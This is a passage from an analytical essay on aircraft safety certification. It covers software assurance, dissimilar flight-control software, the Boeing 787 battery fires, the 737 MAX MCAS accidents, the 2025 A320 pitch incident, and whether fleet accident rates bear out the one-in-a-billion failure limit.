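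Rushby doubted that it does. By 2011, software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several incidents, although the programs involved had flown far fewer than a billion hours. He thought the failure rate of recent software might be 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. If testing of the whole aircraft shows that the second factor is below 10⁻³, level A may deliver a probability of imperfection no better than about 10⁻⁴. Rushby acknowledges that this estimate is rough because it mixes failures per hour with failures per use.

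In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) argued that experience justifies using software developed to the higher assurance levels where the required failure rate is as low as 10⁻⁹. They also admitted that nobody had experience of assessing a probability of imperfection.

Daniels and Tudor reject most attempts to give software a failure rate, but they too consider the process sufficient. They write that in nearly 30 years, no aircraft had been lost on a passenger flight because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements. This is good evidence that the process catches coding errors, but weaker evidence that the requirements themselves are right. It also can't separate the effect of the standard from that of experienced companies, thorough accident investigations and slow design changes. Rushby credits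 all of these, and he worried that manufacturers were outsourcing software to firms without the same safety culture.

### A complex channel with a simple backup

Littlewood had earlier multiplied the probability that a complex main system fails by the probability that its simple backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby proved that this multiplication is valid if both probabilities are known, because a failure of the main system on one occasion does not change whether the backup contains a fault.

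In practice, an assessor has to estimate both probabilities, and the estimates may not be independent. If the main system fails a test, for example, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore added a term, C, for causes that the two channels share:

P(both fail) ≤ C + P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

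They suggested 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for the main system and 10⁻² for the backup, which gives a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ each time the system has to act. Reducing the last two figures to 10⁻⁴ each would cut their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay at about 10⁻⁵ because C would still be 10⁻⁵. If the aircraft needed the system only once in 10,000 flight hours, the failure rate would be about 10⁻⁹ per hour. This reduction would not apply to a system in constant use.

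In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood adapted the argument to continuous control, as in fly-by-wire aircraft. If the complex channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the simple one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound on the system's failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Their analysis covers only failures to finish a calculation in time and assumes the engineers set the right deadlines. The problem of dependent estimates also remains in later work. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", meaning a failure probability so low that it makes no practical difference.

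On an aircraft, the simple channel could be a monitor that raises an alarm when the main system behaves dangerously. Littlewood and Rushby argue that it should check the aircraft's safety, not the main system's detailed requirements. They cite an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge was sending correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. A monitor also adds a risk, because a false alarm can shut down a healthy system.

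### Dissimilar flight-control computers

Airbus protects against design errors by using different programs. The A320 has two types of computer for pitch and roll control, which come from different suppliers and use different processors. The command and monitoring channels in each type also run different software, so there are four programs in all.

Boeing instead runs the same source code in all three lanes of each of the 777's three primary flight computers. The lanes use different processors, from Intel, Motorola and AMD, and different compilers translate the code for them. This protects against a fault in a processor or compiler but not against a mistake in the source code. Boeing relies on development assurance to address such mistakes, and on a simpler direct mode that bypasses the primary computers.

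Littlewood and Rushby report that Airbus flight controls have flown a huge number of hours with apparently no critical failure in the parts where Airbus used dissimilar software. The software involved in a 2008 A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, used a faulty method to filter sensor data and had no dissimilar backup. The Airbus record is encouraging, but it can't be used to separate the benefit of using different programs from the benefit of writing each one carefully. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs can still share faults. Teams given the same wrong requirement may also all implement it.

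Regulators disagree about whether one well-developed program is enough. According to Daniels and Tudor, EASA told a meeting that it would not accept development assurance as the only protection against an error that could disable all flight controls. EASA requires independence but says it does not insist on dissimilar software. In 2022, it was still trying to settle its differences with the FAA.

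Daniels and Tudor think EASA's position has a weak basis. They trace it to a 2014 draft that the agency never formally issued and to a position paper that has since been withdrawn. Their criticism of these documents is fair, but it doesn't settle how much protection a second program provides, and they call for more research on that. A second program also costs money that could go into improving the first.

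### Formal proof

Tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs. Formal methods use mathematics to show that a program has a certain property for every possible input, for example that it never divides by zero. DO-178C has a supplement that lets applicants use such proofs as evidence. Rushby explains that the analysis may raise false alarms but must not miss an error of the kind it is meant to detect.

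A proof can replace some tests but not all of them. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a slide presentation on the draft, lists some testing as necessary even with the fullest use of formal methods. A proof about source code, for instance, does not show that the processor will run the code as expected. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that Airbus and Dassault Aviation saved money by replacing some tests with proofs, partly because repeating the verification during maintenance took less time.

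Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial in which researchers planted 48 errors in six functions of car software. A human reviewer, a conventional tool and a formal tool each found all 48. The formal tool, which Tudor's company makes, also found an error that nobody had planted, and it took 60 to 80 percent less time. The trial suggests that the formal tool's main benefit was speed, since the other methods missed only one error.

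A proof cannot make up for a wrong specification, so Rushby wants engineers to apply formal methods earlier, to the system requirements. Rockwell Collins had already reported useful results from checking software requirements against safety properties.

### Does software need to be ultra-reliable?

Bishop argues that an aircraft can be safe enough even if its software does not meet the limit. He starts with a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, roughly what testing can demonstrate. With 100 critical systems on each aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, that rate would lead to about 500,000 fatal accidents a year if every failure were fatal. The actual number was about 40, from all causes. The software must therefore be much more reliable than testing can show, or its failures must seldom cause accidents, or both.

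Bishop's argument relies on two protections. Backup systems and pilots can prevent a software failure from becoming an accident, and engineers can correct a fault throughout the fleet once it has appeared. If the fleet stays on the ground during each attempted repair, the expected number of accidents over its whole life is at most:

N × P(a failure causes an accident) / P(engineers fix the fault after a failure)

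Bishop's example has one dangerous fault, a 1 in 1,000 chance that a failure causes an accident, and a 1 in 10 chance that the fault is successfully fixed after each failure. The fleet can expect ten failures and 0.01 accidents before the fault is fixed, however frequently it is triggered. If the aircraft keep flying during repairs that take three months, this rises to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents. Over the fleet's 16 million operating hours, that averages 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, compared with 10⁻⁷ if nobody fixed the fault.

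The first passengers would face a higher risk than the average. Until engineers fix the fault, the accident rate could be 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit. Bishop acknowledges that regulators do not accept this kind of argument. He suggests using it as a backup in case a claim that the software has no dangerous faults turns out to be wrong.

The result also depends on how often backups and pilots prevent an accident, which Bishop estimated rather than measured. If one failure in ten caused an accident instead of one in 1,000, his model would predict about two accidents over the life of the fleet.

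## What has gone wrong when the safety analysis was mistaken?

Three times since 2013, an aircraft type that had passed its safety analysis has done something the analysis had ruled out or treated as manageable. Batteries overheated on two Boeing 787s, an automatic trim function brought down two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, and an Airbus A320 pitched down in cruise without a command from its pilots. Only the 737 MAX accidents killed anyone. Investigators traced the 787 and 737 MAX failures largely to assumptions engineers made before they calculated any probabilities. The A320 investigation was still open in August 2026.

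### The Boeing 787 battery

The 787 has two lithium-ion batteries of the same model, each with eight cells. One is the main battery, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity on the ground. The existing rules did not adequately cover how such batteries fail, so the FAA added nine special conditions in 2007. One required the design to prevent thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself uncontrollably. Boeing hired the electronics company Thales to design the electrical subsystem, and Thales hired GS Yuasa of Japan to develop and build the batteries.

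*Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, reconstructs Boeing's safety analysis of the battery. Boeing classed venting with smoke and fire as catastrophic, and venting without fire as hazardous. It concluded that only overcharging could start a fire, and required overcharging to be extremely improbable (10⁻⁹ per flight hour). It listed a short circuit inside a cell among the causes of venting without fire. Boeing predicted that cells would vent about once in ten million flight hours, which is the limit for a hazardous condition, and found no single battery failure with catastrophic effects.

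The predicted rate came from about 14,000 industrial cells that GS Yuasa had built to a similar design, none of which had failed. The amount of data may have been sufficient. Each aircraft has 16 cells, so supporting a rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour at 95 percent confidence takes about 480 million cell hours without a failure, which 14,000 cells running continuously would reach in about four years. The larger problem was that the data might not apply to an aircraft, where cells go through altitude changes and possibly harsher use. The NTSB found no documented comparison of the two environments.

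Boeing and its suppliers also assumed that thermal runaway in one cell would not spread to the others. Their main evidence was a single test in November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell to cause a short circuit. The neighbouring cells warmed but did not vent. But GS Yuasa tested a pre-production battery without the electrical grounding it would have on the aircraft, and at a typical in-flight temperature instead of the maximum of 70°C. After the incidents, Japanese investigators repeated the test on three batteries. The runaway spread in both grounded batteries, one at 70°C and one at 30°C, but not in the ungrounded one at 30°C. American investigators found that it also spread through an ungrounded battery at 70°C.

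There had been warnings during development. A test battery caught fire while charging at a supplier's building in November 2006, and a cell vented in a laboratory in July 2009. Engineers suspected internal short circuits both times, and the suppliers redesigned the battery after each event with Boeing's approval. The 2009 runaway stayed within one cell, which seemed to support the assumption that a runaway would not spread. The NTSB rejected that interpretation because the test was not designed to show whether one would.

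On 7 January 2013, a mechanic in Boston found smoke and flames coming from the auxiliary power unit's battery on a parked Japan Airlines 787. A short circuit in one cell had set off all eight. Nine days later, a main battery vented on an All Nippon Airways flight, and the crew made an emergency landing. The whole 787 fleet had by then flown less than 52,000 hours. If the prediction had been right, the expected number of events and the chance of two or more would have been:

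Expected events = 52,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.0052

P(two or more) = 1 − e^(−0.0052) × (1 + 0.0052) ≈ 1.35 × 10⁻⁵

That is about 1 in 74,000. A single event would have had a chance of about 1 in 190, which could plausibly be bad luck. Choosing the worst result in hindsight makes a coincidence more likely, but even among a hundred independent predictions like this one, the chance that any would fail so badly is only about 1 in 740. The observed rate was one event per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the prediction. Two events are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but even the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval is almost 50 times the prediction.

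The FAA grounded the American 787s on 16 January, and authorities elsewhere did the same. In April the FAA approved a redesign with more insulation between the cells and a narrower charging range. Boeing also put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke and heat out of the aircraft. This fail-safe measure protects the aircraft even if a battery overheats, which matters because nobody discovered what had started the short circuit. The NTSB found that GS Yuasa's manufacturing process could leave wrinkles and metal debris in the cells. French investigators replied that nobody had found debris in the Boston battery, and wanted the report to state that the root cause was unknown.

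Boeing engineers authorised to act for the FAA had reviewed the safety assessment, as had the FAA's own engineers, but neither group noticed the gap. The FAA had not audited GS Yuasa before the fire because it regarded the battery as a redundant system and therefore not a critical component.

In recommendation A-14-119, the NTSB asked the FAA to give its engineers written guidance and training on assumptions. Applicants using new technology would have to identify and justify their assumptions, data and methods, and be conservative enough where the evidence was weak. The FAA cited this recommendation in its 2024 rule and said the accompanying circular addressed it.

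But Boeing already had similar guidance. It told the FAA that it was using a draft circular that made the same demands, prepared by an advisory committee that finished its work in 2002. Official guidance gives the FAA a firmer basis for insisting that those demands be met, but someone still has to notice which assumption lacks support.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the aircraft flies at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS operates only when the pilots are flying manually with the flaps up.

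The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) and the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) both examined how the function was approved. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) was a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators. Its chairman, Christopher Hart, had been acting chairman of the NTSB when the NTSB adopted the battery report.

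Boeing classed unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. This meant that its probability had to be kept below about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour and, more importantly, that the ban on single failures did not apply, because it covers only catastrophic conditions. MCAS could therefore act on the reading of one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. If Boeing had classed unintended activation as catastrophic, the ban would have ruled out that design no matter how reliable the sensor was.

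Another part of the analysis treated an MCAS failure as hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the failure probability by 1 in 1,000, a figure for how often the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope. The system's own failure probability then had to be no higher than 10⁻⁴. The JATR objected that the figure came from guidance on choosing test flights and was not a standard way to show compliance with the systems rule.

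The "major" classification depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise an unintended movement of the stabiliser, trim it out immediately and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim. The NTSB noted that these assumptions were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance, and that Boeing used them for all its models.

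Pilots were expected to respond in four seconds, taking one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move only about 1.1 degrees in that time, which the pilots could easily overcome. The JATR found no studies to support the FAA's figures for response times. The three-second reaction time dated from decades earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and the FAA had written it for test pilots who knew which failure was coming. A NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected.

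Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating the fault that might cause the movement. On the real aircraft, a bad angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column, and produces alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots in the simulator did not have these distractions.

In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. The new version could move the stabiliser by about 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6 degrees. Pilots assessed the hazard again in a simulator, and Boeing left the severity class unchanged. According to the JATR, the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment were never updated to describe the extension.

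### Delegated review of the 737 MAX

American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. Boeing has had its own organisation for this work since 2009, and at the time of the JATR review it had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for five aircraft families.

The FAA at first delegated about 40 percent of the 737 MAX certification plans to Boeing's organisation, and later delegated more. It initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review but then delegated those too. The FAA's engineers saw only a summary of the hazard assessment, without its important assumptions, and received it too late to influence the design. Descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents. Information about MCAS was also removed from Boeing's draft crew manual, so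 the FAA board that considers pilot training was not fully aware of the function.

The panel found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees acting for the FAA. It thought delegation, which most regulators use, could be safe with adequate oversight, but that MCAS would probably have been designed more safely if the FAA had been involved in certifying it. That is plausible, because an engineer who saw the whole function described in one place would almost certainly have noticed that it relied on a single sensor. Still, FAA engineers had reviewed the 787 battery assessment and overlooked its central assumption.

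### The accidents and the reforms

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. After the pilots raised the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds to push the nose down, and it activated again five seconds after they trimmed the nose back up. Later, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few.

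A different crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several activations, the captain switched off the electric trim, and the crew flew on to their destination using the manual trim wheel.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The left sensor's reading had suddenly jumped to 59 degrees above the right sensor's. This crew did switch off the electric trim, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. The JATR notes that the manual wheel becomes harder to turn as speed increases and the aircraft gets further out of trim. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was apparently working again, and MCAS made its final nose-down input.

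The sensors seem to have failed for different reasons. Indonesian investigators concluded in their final report that a repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for their accident, while the NTSB thought an object, most likely a bird, had probably struck the sensor. The design was vulnerable to all of these causes, so fixing any one of them would not have made it safe.

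After the first accident, the FAA told crews how to respond to unintended trim but let the aircraft keep flying, even though it had estimated that more crashes would follow if nobody fixed MCAS. It grounded the 737 MAX in the United States three days after the second accident. The FAA's (2021) summary of its return-to-service review listed the use of a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues. The revised software compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and lets pilots overpower it with the control column.

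The NTSB made seven recommendations in September 2019. It wanted manufacturers to account for multiple simultaneous alerts when they predict how pilots will respond, and it asked the FAA for better methods of checking those predictions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the NTSB wanted similar reassessments of most other passenger aircraft. The JATR urged the FAA to finish updating its systems rule because applicants were still using what the JATR called "geriatric guidance", but the update took another five years.

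Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA may no longer delegate the review of a safety assessment for a critical feature of a large passenger aircraft until it has checked the assessment's assumptions about human behaviour. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can act on safety-critical functions without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and anyone who interferes with their work can face civil penalties. Under the Act, the FAA must also require assessments of significant changes to existing designs to use realistic pilot response times.

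These provisions directly address what happened on the 737 MAX. However, the limit on delegation covers only assumptions about human behaviour, so it would not have applied to the assumption that one hot battery cell would not heat its neighbours.

### The Airbus A320 flight-control computers

The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers, known as ELACs, and if the one controlling pitch fails, the other takes over. Airbus has not published its safety analysis of them, but EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) describes a worst case in which the elevators could move without a command and load the aircraft beyond what its structure can bear. That would be a catastrophic failure condition, so an approved design should have made it extremely improbable and kept any single failure from causing it.

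The safety analysis assumed, perhaps wrongly, that a faulty elevator aileron computer (ELAC) would disconnect before it could send a harmful command. Each ELAC compares the results of its command and monitoring channels so that it can detect a fault and disconnect.

On 30 October 2025, an A320 on JetBlue Flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent copy of the agency's records. The pilots diverted to Tampa without further incident. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* reports that JetBlue told the FAA the second ELAC had shown a pitch fault and had been replaced.

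The explanation is less certain. According to preliminary information from French investigators in the BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the nose dropped for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, probably while control was switching from one ELAC to the other. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) warned airlines that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. High-energy particles can change data in a computer's memory, so the mechanism is possible, but that does not show that it happened on this flight.

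EASA's July 2026 directive was more cautious. It called a malfunction of the ELAC a "possible contributing factor" and did not mention solar flares. The NTSB likewise called the software's design a possible factor, and its investigators had also sent other components to their manufacturers for testing. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* describes a lawsuit by three passengers against JetBlue, Airbus and Thales. The passengers allege that the airline already knew of a recurring fault that caused uncommanded pitch changes.

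On 28 November 2025, before the cause was confirmed, EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives. EASA's directive required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight after 29 November, though they could fly an aircraft up to three times without passengers to get it to a place that could do the work. The directive applied to about 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). The fix for newer aircraft was essentially to undo a recent software update, which took a few hours at most, but some older aircraft needed new hardware.

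Acting on a suspicion made sense because the earlier software was available and the worst outcome was the loss of an aircraft. EASA's 2026 directive kept the requirement but also allowed airlines to install other approved versions of the computer. If Airbus is right about the software, an update to an established system introduced a weakness that the approval process did not catch.

### Which errors would a more exact calculation have caught?

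The table sorts the errors into four kinds. The A320 entries are provisional.

| Error | 787 battery | 737 MAX | A320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong severity class | An internal short circuit counted only as a cause of venting without fire | Unintended MCAS activation classed as major | None known |
| Missing failure mode | Thermal runaway spreading through the battery | A sensor fault causing repeated activation along with several alerts | Suspected: data corruption by radiation |
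| False independence | One cell's failure assumed not to affect the others | Pilots relied on as a safeguard, though the same fault distracted them | Not established |
| Wrong human assumption | None identified | Prompt and correct response | None known |

More exact arithmetic would not have caught a wrong severity class, because the class sets the limit before anyone calculates a probability. Suppose a faulty sensor triggers MCAS once in 200,000 flight hours, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The design meets the limit for a major condition, and calculating the rate more precisely would not change that. If engineers classed the condition as catastrophic, the design would fail however low the rate, because a single sensor failure can cause the condition.

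Nor does arithmetic reveal a missing failure mode, because nobody has entered it in the fault tree.

Wrongly assuming that failures are independent is a similar problem, because analysts can include a shared cause only if they suspect one. For example, a solar storm could raise the risk of failure in both ELACs, much as difficult inputs can make separately written programs fail together. Multiplying the two average failure probabilities would then understate the chance of losing both computers.

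A calculation could have exposed the assumption about pilots, but only with data that nobody had collected. At the same sensor rate, if one crew in ten failed to recover, fatal accidents would occur at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, 500 times the catastrophic limit. To meet the limit, no more than one crew in 5,000 could fail. Two of the three crews in the NTSB's account lost their aircraft. Three flights are far too few to estimate a rate, but two losses among them are hard to reconcile with one failure in 5,000. The FAA's method leaves crew errors out of the calculation, so it does not estimate how often crews would fail.

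The only plainly wrong number was the predicted venting rate for the 787 battery. A stricter statistical analysis of the 14,000 industrial cells would not have corrected it, because those cells were in a different environment.

Engineers could have tested the critical assumptions about both aircraft before certification. They could have repeated the 787 nail test on a grounded battery at 70°C, and started the 737 MAX simulator session with a failed sensor and let all the alerts sound.

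## Do aircraft in service achieve the figure?

In large jets as a group, system failures cause fatal accidents at less than a tenth of the rate regulators allowed for all systems together when they derived the figure. But nobody can tell from accident records whether a particular failure condition on a particular aircraft type stays below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

### Recent accident rates

Three organisations publish worldwide accident figures, and they count different aircraft. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers Western-built jets over 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes). The *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, also covers turboprops and smaller aircraft. Human Progress' *Global Airline Safety Improved as Accident Rates Fell in 2025* quotes figures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO),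 the United Nations agency for aviation.

| Source | Fatal accidents in 2025 | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | 3 | 0.09 |
| ICAO | 4 | 0.11 |
| IATA | 8 | 0.21 |

Four of the eight accidents IATA counted involved turboprops, and the other four involved jets. Boeing counted fewer jet accidents because it excludes those whose cause is still undetermined. It therefore leaves out Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed at Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 260 people.

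A single year's figures are weak evidence about safety. ICAO's count of fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, while IATA's count of deaths on board rose from 244 to 394. IATA (2026) reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights over the five years to 2025. The fatal accident rate Boeing reports for the last ten years is 60 percent lower than for the ten before.

### System failures and the original budget

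Boeing lists 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025 and assigns each to one main category. It doesn't give the flight hours for that decade, but they can be estimated from cumulative totals. Jets had flown 1,969 million hours by the end of 2025, and the Flight Safety Foundation, citing an earlier Boeing edition, puts the total at 1,260 million by the end of 2014. Subtracting the earlier total and about 60 million hours for 2015 leaves roughly 650 million hours.

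| Category | Fatal accidents, 2016–2025 | Rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 31 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| System or component failure, excluding engines | 3 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Engine failure | 2 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Both kinds of failure | 5 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

Regulators divided a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour among a hundred failure conditions. That budget is about 13 times the observed rate for both kinds of failure. The observed rate is based on only five accidents, but its 95 percent upper bound, 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, is still a sixth of the budget. System failures caused 16 percent of accidents, compared with the 10 percent that regulators assumed in the 1960s, though with so few accidents the true share could be anywhere from about 5 to 34 percent.

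The count of five is uncertain for other reasons too. The two 737 MAX crashes involved the same design flaw, yet the Ethiopian one is listed under system failure and the Lion Air one under loss of control. A 2016 EgyptAir crash was missing from the statistics until recently, when investigators' findings changed its category from "unknown" to "fire". IATA found that 37 percent of the accidents from 2019 to 2023 still had no published final report.

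The categories also do not match the scope of section 25.1309. In November 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo jet separated from the wing during take-off, and 14 people died. The parts that attach an engine to the wing are structure, which has separate rules. Boeing also counts accidents with only one death, while a catastrophic failure condition involves at least two.

None of this would reverse the main comparison. If systems had caused all 31 accidents and the Air India crash, the rate would be 4.9 × 10⁻⁸, about half the budget. A stricter test includes the 57 accidents that destroyed an aircraft without killing anyone, since some of those may have been catastrophic failures that everyone survived by luck. That brings the number of aircraft destroyed to 81, and systems would have to have caused about 65 of those losses to reach the budget.

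The FAA would not count this as meeting a target, because it says its probability values are not accident-rate goals. The comparison at least shows that the accident rate has stayed below the ceiling from which the figure was derived.

### Why the record cannot confirm the limit for one condition

If an aircraft type has flown 3 × 10⁸ hours and a certain failure condition has never occurred, the zero-failure calculation that testers use gives a 95 percent upper bound on its rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit. If the condition had never occurred on any Western-built jet since 1959, a total of 1,969 million hours, the bound would still be 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. Lowering it to the limit would take three billion hours without an occurrence, and the world fleet would need 38 years to fly that many at the 2025 rate of 78.3 million hours a year.

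If each aircraft has a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, five accidents in 650 million hours average about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ per condition per hour, which is below the one-in-a-billion limit. But the hundred is the same arbitrary assumption as before, and the average can easily be this low even when one condition on one aircraft type is far over the limit, as the faulty activation of MCAS was.

### Downer's argument

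If neither tests nor accident records can establish the figure, confidence in a new jet must have another source. John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, argues in his book *Rational Accidents* and in earlier papers that it comes mainly from experience with earlier designs. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly them for millions of hours, and investigators study the accidents in detail.

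His argument starts with the limits of testing. No test reproduces the world exactly, so engineers must judge which differences matter. Engine makers fire dead birds into running engines, for example, and specialists disagree about how many birds, of what size and at what speed, would represent a real flock. Calculations rest on similar judgments, such as whether two failures are independent. When the target is one failure in a billion hours, a small misjudgment can cause an error larger than the rate being calculated, though it would do little harm if the target were one in a thousand.

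Some accidents will therefore happen because a reasonable belief was wrong. Downer calls these epistemic accidents. His best-known example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its cabin roof in 1988. Engineers had expected a crack in the skin to open a small flap and release the pressure safely, but many tiny cracks joined up instead.

Jets are nevertheless extremely reliable, and Downer thinks service experience explains why. Each accident exposes a mistaken belief, which engineers then correct. Most of what they learn carries over because each new design closely resembles the last. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), he contrasts this with nuclear reactors, which are few and differ from each other. He argues that similar calculations deserve less trust for reactors because there is much less experience to correct them.

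Boeing's figures for four generations of the 737 fit this account fairly well.

| Generation | Aircraft destroyed per million departures |
|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 | 1.76 |
| 737-300, -400 and -500 | 0.88 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 0.16 |
| 737 MAX | 0.27 |

Pilot training, navigation and air traffic control improved over the same decades, so design experience can't be the only reason flying became safer. The rate for the MAX is based on only two accidents. The 787 battery is stronger evidence for Downer's argument, because it used technology with little history in airliners and failed twice before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours.

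### Replies to Downer

Regulators believe the service record vindicates their methods, so the FAA has kept the Concorde values. The record covers many manufacturers and several decades, so it is very unlikely to be luck. But it is evidence for fail-safe design, engineering judgment and numerical limits together, and it doesn't show how much the figure contributes. The FAA also lets experience overrule a calculated 10⁻⁹, which is close to Downer's view.

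A better defence is that the analysis is useful even if nobody believes the final number. Engineers who draw a fault tree can discover before the first flight that two channels share a power supply, or that they need to test for a hidden failure every 250 hours. If they waited to learn these things from aircraft in service, people would die.

Slow change does not guarantee safety either. The 737 MAX followed about fifty years of 737 flying, and a change to one function led to the loss of two aircraft. Experience with the older models was evidence only about the parts that had stayed the same. The Airbus A320 was a much bigger change, because computers took over from mechanical controls, but Littlewood and Rushby knew of no critical failure in the parts of Airbus flight controls with dissimilar software.

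Downer is right that no one knows a new aircraft's rate of catastrophic failure the way they know its weight. He is less convincing if he concludes that calculation matters little, because experience with earlier designs doesn't cover what changes in the next one.

### Monitoring after certification

Everyone in this dispute relies on regulators to notice problems once aircraft are flying. Manufacturers must report certain failures and defects to the FAA. The agency also receives reports of service difficulties and of events seen by air traffic controllers, and it follows accident investigations. Its engineers decide which reports point to a possible safety issue and estimate the risk. A review board then decides how to respond. If the board decides on mandatory action, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect or modify the aircraft or to operate it differently.

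For large aircraft, the engineers use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). A draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives this formula for failures that occur at a constant rate:

Expected deaths = F × U × T × N × CP × FIR × EO

- F is how often the failure occurs per flight hour.
- U is the hours each aircraft flies per day.
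- T is the number of days considered.
- N is the number of aircraft.
- CP is the probability that the failure leads to an unsafe outcome, such as a crash.
- FIR is the share of the people exposed who would die in it.
- EO is the number of people exposed.

Leaving out EO gives "weighted events", in which each crash counts as the fraction of people aboard who die, so a crash that kills half of them counts as a half. For cracks and other wear, engineers replace the constant rate with one that rises with age, and allow for the chance that a mechanic finds the defect in time.

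| Decision | Guideline in the draft handbook |
|---|---|
| Is this a safety issue for the fleet? | 3 expected deaths over its remaining life, or 0.02 weighted events if fewer than 150 people are exposed |
| Is it a safety issue for the individual? | A risk of death of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour |
| How long may the fix take? | Until the fleet reaches 3 expected deaths or 0.02 weighted events; 1 death or 0.0067 events if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic passenger accident |
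| Should passenger flights continue? | As few as practical above 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, and none above 10⁻⁵ |

Unlike the certification limit, the fleet guideline depends on the number of aircraft. In the hypothetical fleet that flies 60 million hours, a failure condition at exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour that kills everyone on board would produce 0.06 weighted events, three times the guideline for smaller aircraft. In the fleet of 5,000 aircraft, it would produce 0.375, or 19 times the guideline. A condition could therefore comply at certification and still need correction once enough aircraft are flying.

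The draft instructs engineers not to use the method to judge whether an earlier certification was valid. After approval, the FAA therefore enforces the 10⁻⁹ limit only indirectly, by correcting conditions that turn out to be too risky. Certification calls for caution when data are weak, but the draft calls for best estimates because overstated risks could divert limited staff from more serious problems. When an important input is very uncertain, the draft recommends repeating the calculation with high and low values.

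### The 737 MAX estimate

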